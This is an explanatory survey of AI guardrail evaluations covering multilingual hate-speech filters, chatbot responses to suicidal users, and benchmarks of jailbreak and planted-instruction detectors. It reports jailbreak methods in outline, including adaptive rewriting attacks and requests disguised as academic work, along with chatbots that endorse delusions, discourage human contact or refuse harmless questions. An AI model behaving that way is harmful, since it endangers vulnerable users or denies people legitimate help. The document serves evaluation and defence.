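The differences between languages can be larger. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open filters in eleven languages, using cases that native speakers had written or checked. The harmful cases expressed hatred without slurs or swearing. The harmless ones deliberately resembled hate speech, for example by quoting an insult to condemn it. The table gives results for two of the more capable filters, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard.

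| Language | Harmless cases flagged, Qwen3Guard | Harmless cases flagged, PolyGuard | Hateful cases missed, Qwen3Guard | Hateful cases missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 60.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 65.4% | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 56.7% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

Both filters miss far more hate speech in Hindi than in other languages, and they are barely better than chance at ranking hateful Hindi cases above harmless ones. Their false positive rate is lowest in Hindi, but that alone does not show that they treat Hindi speakers best. In nine of the eleven languages, the two filters separate hateful from harmless cases much better than a smaller version of Qwen3Guard does. In Arabic and Hindi they improve on it little or not at all, although PolyGuard's training covered both languages. The gap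 between the best- and worst-served languages is therefore wider for the more capable filters.

The false positive rates would be much lower in ordinary traffic, which contains few such difficult cases. Both filters were designed to check requests to chatbots, which is a somewhat different task from moderating hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds moderation systems, though they did not test its products.

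A raw comparison between groups can also mislead when the test sentences differ in more than the group they name. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models as hate-speech classifiers. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved slurs that some groups have reclaimed. When the researchers compared sentences that were identical except for the group named, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points. The group's name therefore explained only part of the gap, although people who use reclaimed slurs among themselves would still have more of their messages blocked.

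The same method revealed a gap in protection for women that the models' overall scores had hidden. All four classifiers had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless cases) above 95%, but Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but recognised the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

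Wang and Song then gave the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic, but this did not significantly reduce the gap for women. The definition did not mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Adding a written policy can therefore weaken protection for a group it omits, so a deployer should repeat the test for every group after changing the wording.

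Safety training can produce similar differences. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to refuse hateful requests targeting some groups than others. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that models often protect prominent racial and religious groups better than disabled people, but also refuse harmless requests that mention those prominent groups. Answers can also depend on how users reveal their identity. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), users who stated they were Black got more guarded answers, while users who wrote in dialect got less filtered and more negative ones. The paper suggests that explicit identity terms trigger safety behaviour that dialect does not, though it infers this from the answers alone.

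*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes an evaluation of answers to refugees and asylum seekers in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. Native speakers scored the answers, and the team turned recurring failures, such as referrals to unsafe services, into written policies in English and Farsi. Guardrails using these policies gave different scores depending on whether the same policy was written in English or Farsi. They also approved claims they could not check, such as that an aid organisation existed.

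The team then gave the guardrails tools such as web search. In a demonstration with 35 participants, the versions with and without tools reached the same verdict 90% of the time. In one case, a web search revealed a factual error that the version without tools missed. The benefit depended on the model acting as judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 4.1 tool calls per case, while GPT-5 Nano made only 0.2.

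A buyer who wants to compare a filter's performance across languages needs enough test cases in each. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a filter's true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, testing it on 100 cases per language will produce an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst results by chance alone. Reliably detecting one language with an error rate ten points higher takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 800. They recommend reporting false positives and missed harm separately for each language, along with the number of cases and the gap expected by chance.

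## Protecting children and users in distress

A filter can recognise most insults from a single message, but distress is harder to spot. Suppose Leo, who is 15, tells a chatbot that nobody would miss him. A week later, in a new conversation, he asks for help wording a message that offers his guitar to a friend. Most people who ask for such help are in no danger, but after what Leo said earlier, his request may be a warning sign.

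Leo is the person at risk, not someone trying to misuse the chatbot, and a cold refusal could end the only conversation in which he has mentioned how he feels. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review for the American crisis service Crisis Text Line, found that some chatbots missed signs of suicide risk, while others refused harmless questions such as "What is suicide?"

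The danger also tends to build slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks into delusions or a suicidal crisis. Zuromski and colleagues cite a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot, and a 16-year-old who died in 2025 after a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. Lawsuits have followed, and so have laws on companion chatbots, which companies build for emotional connection.

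### Detecting distress

Detection starts with individual messages. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and steer users towards help. Classifiers also block replies that break the company's policy, with stronger protection for minors and people who aren't logged in. OpenAI acknowledged that some harmful replies had got through, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

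Chatbots can handle explicit statements of distress more easily than indirect ones. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, found that chatbots broadly agreed with experts about very low and very high risk but failed to distinguish the levels in between. Teenagers often speak indirectly. In a study that Zuromski and colleagues cite, researchers posing as a teenage girl told chatbots that she wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea.

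Crises, like serious misuse, make up such a small share of traffic that false alarms are hard to avoid. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or about 1,500 per million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap somewhat, and OpenAI warned that the estimates could change significantly as its methods improved.

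It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 90% of these messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about one flag in 23 would be correct. A gentler reply may be reasonable after such a flag, but calling the user's family would usually be a mistake.

A detector that looks only at Leo's latest message would also miss the connection between his two requests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy called safety summaries. When a conversation raises a serious concern, a separate model writes a short factual note. The system keeps the note for a limited time and gives it to ChatGPT if it becomes relevant to a later conversation. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. An error in a note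 could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary request as a sign of danger, although OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences when it tested the notes in everyday chats.

OpenAI reported that the May 2026 updates improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%, and in conversations about harming others by 16%. It did not give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

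### Careful replies, referrals and alerts

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations to a reasoning model when it detected signs of acute distress. The company's stated reason is that its reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). A false alarm does little more than slow the answer, but if the system misses the distress, the ordinary model handles the conversation.

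When a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT also refers them to a crisis service, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. It suggests breaks during very long sessions. A referral does little harm when the user doesn't need it, but it leaves a person in crisis to contact the service themselves. A study of 29 chatbots, cited by Zuromski and colleagues, found that most offered emergency resources but often gave inaccurate details about them.

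Since May 2026, adults can also ask ChatGPT to alert someone they know. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how this works:

1. The user nominates an adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
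3. Trained staff review the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief message that self-harm came up and a suggestion to check in. The message contains no details or transcripts of the chat.

Human review should remove many false alarms, but it requires staff to read a very private conversation. A mistaken alert could embarrass the user or strain a friendship, and a missed or late alert could leave a person alone in an emergency. The feature protects only people who set it up beforehand.

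When a user poses a threat to other people, OpenAI's reviewers can ban the user and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. In August 2025, the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

### Estimating age and involving parents

Some protections depend on the user's age, but children can enter a false date of birth. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) introduced a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the stated age, how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active and how their use changes over time. The company's later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user discusses.

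If the model estimates that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT switches the account to a teen version. The teen version limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, depictions of self-harm, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. OpenAI also uses this version when it has too little information about a user's age or is not confident about it.

An adult placed in the teen version by mistake may lose access to legitimate material, such as help with a violent scene in a novel. To leave the teen version, they may have to give Persona, an outside company, a live selfie or a government identity document. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI doesn't receive them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults objected to handing over more personal information to correct the chatbot's error. By November 2026, adults moved into the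 teen version by an updated prediction could verify their age at any time, but not every account had access to verification.

A teenager misclassified as an adult loses the additional protections, probably without noticing. In March 2026, The Decoder described a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. If that rate held across the roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, about 12 million of them would be misclassified.

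OpenAI did not say in its launch announcement how often the system mistakes adults for minors. Even a low rate could matter, because a service may have far more adult users than minors. If 90% of users were adults, and the system identified 88% of the teenagers but mistook 5% of the adults for minors, about a third of the people in the teen version would be adults.

ChatGPT's parental controls let a parent who has linked their account to a teenager's set hours when the chatbot is unavailable, turn off its memory, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The parent cannot read the conversations. A false alert may frighten a family and make a teenager less willing to confide in the chatbot or anyone else. Zuromski and colleagues also warn that in some families involving a parent may put the child at risk, and that fear of parents finding out already keeps some suicidal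 teenagers from seeking help.

### OpenAI's figures on long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide but, after many more messages, give an answer that OpenAI's policy forbids.

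Two months later, OpenAI published the results of an update to GPT-5.

| Area | Previous GPT-5, replies that met the policy | Updated GPT-5, replies that met the policy | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

Automated evaluations produced the first two columns of percentages, using more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each area. For the last column, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable, so the results depended partly on who was judging.

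The clinicians saw a smaller improvement. For psychosis and mania, the automated scores imply that replies falling short of the policy became 89% less common (from 73% to 8%), while the clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies. The comparisons used different older models, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated grader was too generous, but it makes the clinicians' figures important for anyone relying on the rise in automated compliance scores from 27% to 92%.

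OpenAI also reported that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations in which users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. However, a model can withhold instructions and still fail to discourage the user from self-harm.

### Independent tests over many messages

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm linked to chatbots. It replayed 589 selected excerpts of up to 20 messages each. The model being tested replied to each message from the person, and another model, GPT-5.1, scored the reply. The test then continued with the original conversation.

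| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |

The results support OpenAI's account of progress since GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 also never facilitated self-harm in the test, but it failed to discourage it in 30.0% of cases, and in 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. Longer histories also made GPT-5.4 more likely to encourage delusions, even after the researchers accounted for similar replies earlier in the conversation.

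These rates don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Moore and colleagues chose harmful conversations. The earlier replies in those conversations came from other models, so a newer model might never have reached the same point by itself. In earlier checks, the automated grading agreed with human judgements 77.9% of the time. OpenAI and Google partly funded the work.

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots through the same interfaces the public uses. The researchers, from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, had a language model play six characters, including teenagers and an elderly widow. Each character had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with an explicit suicide plan. They collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each and used GPT-5.4 to count harmful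 behaviours such as validating hopelessness or discouraging human contact.

Claude Sonnet 5 showed five or more instances of harmful behaviour in 10.0% of conversations, GPT-5.5 in 16.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 35.8%. The rates were far higher for Grok 4.3 (82.5%), the companion app Replika (76.7%) and three characters on Character.AI (85.0% to 92.5%). The character presented as a therapist was the worst of the three. Even Claude Sonnet 5 showed at least one harmful behaviour in 46.7% of conversations.

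Models that recognised a crisis did not always respond safely. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still had one of the highest rates of harm. When users moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, GPT-5.5's rate of repeated harm fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. GPT-5.4 judged the conversations. Six experts had approved most of the definitions behind the scores, but they did not check its verdicts. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge may favour its own developer's models.

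A third test suggests that a guardrail should step in at the first seriously concerning reply. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and mania, and tried to draw unsafe replies from nine chatbots. Across 810 conversations of up to ten turns, the replies became more concerning as the conversation continued. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one and let the conversation continue, the chatbot's later replies were safer, and the difference was still measurable five turns later.

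Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that a classifier could detect early escalation and rewrite a reply before the user sees it. They also asked 27 clinicians to rate samples of the conversations. The clinicians' ratings correlated only moderately with the automated judge's (0.49, where 1 is perfect), and slightly less with one another's (0.41). One of the lead researchers works for Microsoft, which develops the Copilot chatbot.

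### Clinicians' objections and the missing evidence

Zuromski and colleagues object that many studies treat a crisis referral as proof of a good response. In interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, none reported calling a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them to one, and some found the referral distressing. The reviewers want researchers to study "warm handoffs", in which the chatbot connects the user directly to a human counsellor. OpenAI's Trusted Contact also does more than give out a phone number, but the person it alerts may have no training.

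Warmth, another common measure of quality, can be misleading too. A warm chatbot may persuade a teenager that he is getting enough help, so that he delays seeking a professional. OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent, and it trains ChatGPT to encourage relationships with other people. But in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who described better relationships and healing from trauma, and who also wanted better guardrails. In a survey of students cited by Zuromski and colleagues, 3% of those who used an AI companion said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. A chatbot that is too reluctant to talk could therefore also do harm.

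Nobody yet knows whether the guardrails reduce suicide attempts, psychotic episodes or other harm. OpenAI's figures and the independent tests measure what chatbots write, often to simulated users, and *SimAI* (2026) notes that researchers still need to check whether such findings hold for real people. In August 2026, Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young users over time to see how chatbots affected their suicide risk or whether they sought treatment. Companies hold the data on how many users follow a referral, and outsiders can't examine it. Even for crisis text lines staffed by people, there is evidence of less short-term distress but not enough to show fewer suicidal thoughts or attempts.

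Zuromski and colleagues propose giving high-risk teenagers who consent several short surveys a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they have turned to for help. Researchers could compare the answers with the teenagers' chatbot transcripts to see what happened after a referral, a refusal or a long supportive conversation.

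## How guardrails perform when outsiders test them

Filters for harmful requests and jailbreaks are easier to compare than chatbots' responses to distressed users, because a tester can label a set of prompts in advance and test every product on them. Several groups have done this since 2025, and their rankings differ.

### General models and specialised products

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares five specialised filters with six general-purpose language models, which were simply asked whether each prompt was harmful. Its benchmark, BELLS, uses 990 harmless, borderline and harmful prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreaks and other disguised versions made from them. The table gives some of the results.

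| System | Type | Plain harmful questions caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

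(The paper's summary table swaps the headings of the two detection columns, as its results for each type of harm make clear.)

LLM Guard caught four in five jailbreaks but almost none of the harmful questions asked plainly. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that such products detect the form of familiar jailbreaks rather than the harm in the request. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Prompt Guard, which Meta built to detect jailbreaks and planted instructions. Still, a deployer who installed only Prompt Guard would have had almost no protection against harmful questions asked plainly. NeMo, the best of the specialised products, ran on a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt.

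The general models sometimes answered prompts that they classified as harmful in a separate query. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such prompts, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A second call to the same model, used only as a check, could therefore stop some replies that its safety training lets through.

A year later the specialised products looked much better. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 systems from 17 developers and measured delay and cost as well as errors. This time each specialised product faced only the task it was mainly built for. For content moderation, which means recognising harmful requests or replies, they used 1,100 harmful requests in 11 categories, 300 harmless ones, and a similar set of replies. For jailbreaks, they combined their own prompts with three other collections. *BELLS-O* leaves out Anthropic's Constitutional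 Classifiers because other companies can't install them separately.

| Task | System | Type | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Harmful replies | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Harmful replies | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% |
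| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Planted instructions | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Planted instructions | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% |

Waibl and colleagues compared 28 systems. On content moderation, the leading specialised and general systems did not differ significantly in detection, but the typical specialised one was about five times faster. Cost depends mostly on how the operator runs the model. Checking 1,000 requests with the specialised model Qwen3Guard cost about 13 cents when they were sent one at a time and less than half a cent in batches, while the general model gpt-oss-120b cost about 6 cents. The revised study therefore no longer supports the finding in an earlier version that specialised products were about ten times cheaper.

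Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests, so these results cover only easy cases. Qwen3Guard flagged none of their 300 harmless requests, but it flagged about a quarter of the harder harmless cases that Sabadin and colleagues wrote in English. Even for plainly harmless requests, a guardrail that wrongly flags about 1% could still make no errors in 300 cases, and that rate would be far too high for a busy service.

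General models did better on jailbreaks, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged more than a quarter of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, and Lakera Guard flagged most of them. Whether these are errors depends on the deployer's policy. Waibl and colleagues counted a request for gardening advice as harmless even if the user wrapped it in a jailbreak, but some deployers would want to block anyone who did that. 17 of 19 systems caught less than half of the prompts that used one particular kind of disguise.

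Newer general models improved mostly by flagging fewer harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, but the share of attacks it caught rose only from 76.6% to 77.7%. No general model caught more than 69.2% of planted instructions. However, the researchers had asked these models to look for harm, and the models might have caught more planted instructions if asked to look for those.

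### Why the same filter gets different scores

Three other comparisons cover filters that anyone can download. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested 14 of them on 79,331 samples from four public datasets. The best caught 84.0% of the harmful content, while some larger models missed up to 75%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them new. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark called GuardZoo by relabelling 32,460 samples from nine datasets using a single list of 15 harms.

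All of these comparisons, and BELLS-O, included a version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

| Comparison | Version | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waibl and colleagues | 8B | Plainly harmful or harmless requests | 94.9% of harmful requests caught |
| *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* | 4B | Four public datasets | 84.0% of harmful content caught |
| Young | 8B | Prompts from public datasets | 91.0% classified correctly |
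| Young | 8B | 145 new prompts | 33.8% classified correctly |
| Mo and colleagues | 8B | Nine datasets, relabelled | 76.1% classified correctly |

Scores vary partly because each benchmark has its own policy. An agent that deletes a user's emails without permission breaks GuardZoo's rules, but a filter trained to recognise hate speech and weapons may have no category for it. Without further training, nine filters classified between 45% and 77% of GuardZoo's samples correctly. Mo and colleagues then trained eight of them on GuardZoo's categories, and all scored between 87% and 89%. The weakest, Llama Guard 3 1B, rose from 45.1% to 87.6%. Much of the original difference therefore probably came from mismatched policies, which a buyer can correct by retraining the filter, rather than from a lack of ability.

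The retrained filters did much worse on samples from two sources that the researchers had left out of training. Qwen3Guard 8B's F1 score for unsafe content fell from 91.3 to 36.9, and Llama Guard 3 8B's fell from 90.5 to 66.1. Mo and colleagues also developed a rival system, which beat the retrained filters only slightly on the sources used in training.

Results also depend on the threshold for counting a request as harmful. Qwen3Guard can label a request "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. Waibl and colleagues counted "controversial" as harmful, and a more lenient setting would have caught fewer harmful requests. In Young's tests, the Llama Guard models handled 97% to 99% of harmless prompts correctly but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. They would rank near the top for avoiding false positives but near the bottom for detection, the critical measure in the workshop comparison.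 *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*, from CeSIA, the French AI safety centre behind both BELLS benchmarks, has an online leaderboard that gives equal weight to detection, false positives, delay and cost. Visitors can change the weights, which can change the ranking.

A filter may also score well on public collections of jailbreaks because its developers trained it on them. Young suggests this as a reason for Qwen3Guard's fall from 91.0% to 33.8%. But the new prompts were also harder, because many presented a harmful request as business or academic work. The experiment can't show how much of the fall came from unfamiliar wording and how much from better disguise. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points.

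Young recommends judging filters by how little their scores fall on new prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did best by that measure, with a drop of 6.5 points. But it was also one of two filters that sometimes generated harmful content when they should have returned a verdict. A small drop can also mean that a filter does badly on both old and new prompts, so buyers need to see the scores as well.

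Even new prompts can favour some products. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful requests, well ahead of the other systems. Waibl and colleagues were suspicious because another Mistral model had written some of the prompts. When they had a different model paraphrase those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed.

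### Errors by automatic judges

Testers can score a filter against labels prepared in advance, but they have to assess a chatbot's reply to tell whether a jailbreak worked. Researchers usually use an automated judge for this.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with human readers. The researchers used five kinds of attack on four open models and collected 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had scored as harmful. People considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Four other judges then classified a sample of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, and on average did only slightly better than guessing. Using several judges did not reliably solve the problem, because on some topics they nearly always agreed with one another and were still wrong.

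Such mistakes can make an attack look much more successful than it was. A simple correction is

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

where precision is the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. If a judge reports that an attack succeeded 80% of the time, but only a quarter of the flagged replies are harmful, the corrected rate is 20%. One of the five attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts at each question and keeps the reply that a judge rates worst. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but after correction it was the least successful. With so many attempts, it had found the judge's mistakes more often than the model's.

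The study tested judges under unfavourable conditions. It used fairly small models and left out every reply that the first judge had passed as safe, most of which were probably plain refusals that any judge would recognise. Its result still casts doubt on benchmarks whose labels come from models. In GuardZoo, people decided the labels for only the 12,327 samples on which three language models disagreed. The other 20,133 labels rest on the models' agreement, although Mo and colleagues describe GuardZoo as human-annotated.

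Testers can get more accurate results by designing a judge for the task and checking it against human reviewers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if the reply complied, addressed the original request and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. On 600 replies, this procedure agreed with human reviewers 89.0% of the time. It counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. Its errors therefore tend to make models look safer than they are, the opposite of the problem in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

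### Attacks on complete systems

Timm and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, used this judge to compare the safeguards of leading providers. In summer 2026 they assembled 1,500 jailbreaks, mostly by combining methods adapted from public sources, and tried them on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. The cost estimates for the two strongest models come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

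| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The judge's errors are too small to explain the difference between providers, but they make the counts of zero less certain. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests will appear to work on about 69% and will not count as universal.

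Newer models were not always safer. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal in biology against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. Timm and colleagues point out that someone refused by one model can try another, so the weakest widely available model limits how much the stronger ones protect the public. They also argue that the weaker providers could fix these problems with methods their competitors already use and have described publicly.

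Timm and colleagues prepared all their attacks in advance, so their results are weak evidence about attackers who adapt. *aiXamine* (2026) gave Grok 4.1 a score of 99.1 out of 100 against a fixed set of jailbreaks but 38.0 against an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request in response to the replies. Gemini 3's score fell from 94.9 to 20.0. Claude 4.5's fell only from 99.5 to 96.0, so strong resistance to this particular attack is possible. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted. In a 2025 study, adaptive attackers broke most of the published defences tested.

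### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first by finding and applying a publicly known weakness, but more than seven hours and a new method to jailbreak the second. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

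Two systems are too few to establish a rate of progress, and biology is one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, reports that getting past safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably safer. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and AISI attributes the rest mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

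Some of that effort has since gone into cybersecurity. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. That is much longer than the ten minutes that subjects other than biology had taken in the earlier comparison, although the models and requests were different. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

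The hours experts need to break a safeguard are also an unstable measure of its strength, because attackers' tools improve. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute's red team wore down one model with a program that sent it thousands of prompts. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that took seven hours to break in 2025 might take less time now, even if nobody has changed it.

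A delay can still be useful. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts, and its tests count an answer as a success without establishing that it is accurate or that a novice could use it. AISI also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models give society time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available. That time may be short, since open models are only four to eight months behind the leading closed ones, according to AISI's report.

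AISI can make these measurements only with developers' cooperation. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute might lose access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By December, it had tested GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). That test measured how well the models could hack, not how well their safeguards prevented misuse.

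### Where the evidence shows maturity

The evidence of maturity is strongest for filters that recognise plainly harmful requests and replies. Several products from different developers now do this quickly and cheaply, and a buyer can repeat the tests. Sabadin and colleagues' results for Arabic and Hindi are a reason to repeat them in every language the service supports and to include borderline cases.

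Jailbreak detectors sold as separate products are not at that stage, because those that catch most attacks also block many harmless requests. The best providers' complete systems can withstand expert attacks for hours in the subjects they defend most heavily. This is real progress, but it is little evidence of how well other subjects or other providers' systems are defended. The evidence is thinnest for the way people increasingly use these models. BELLS-O did not test attacks spread over several turns, agents or real traffic, and the FAR.AI comparison did not test agents either. A deployer who gives an agent access to customers' accounts can't use any of these rankings to judge whether the agent is safe.

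## What a buyer of guardrail products gets

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to explain charges, tell customers their balance and help them report a lost card. The language model behind it already has safety training, but the bank also wants its own filter. It can rent one from its cloud provider, buy one from a security company, or download a free model and run it itself.

### What is for sale

Cloud platforms sell filters alongside the language models they host. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* describes what three major platforms offered in early 2025. All three could check requests and replies for hate speech, violence, sexual content and self-harm, detect attempts to manipulate the model, and stop personal data from leaking. Customers could add their own forbidden words or topics and adjust how strict the filters were.

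Separate security products work with models from different suppliers, so the bank could change its model and keep its filter. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) found that these products include online services, software that runs on the customer's own computers, and a browser extension.

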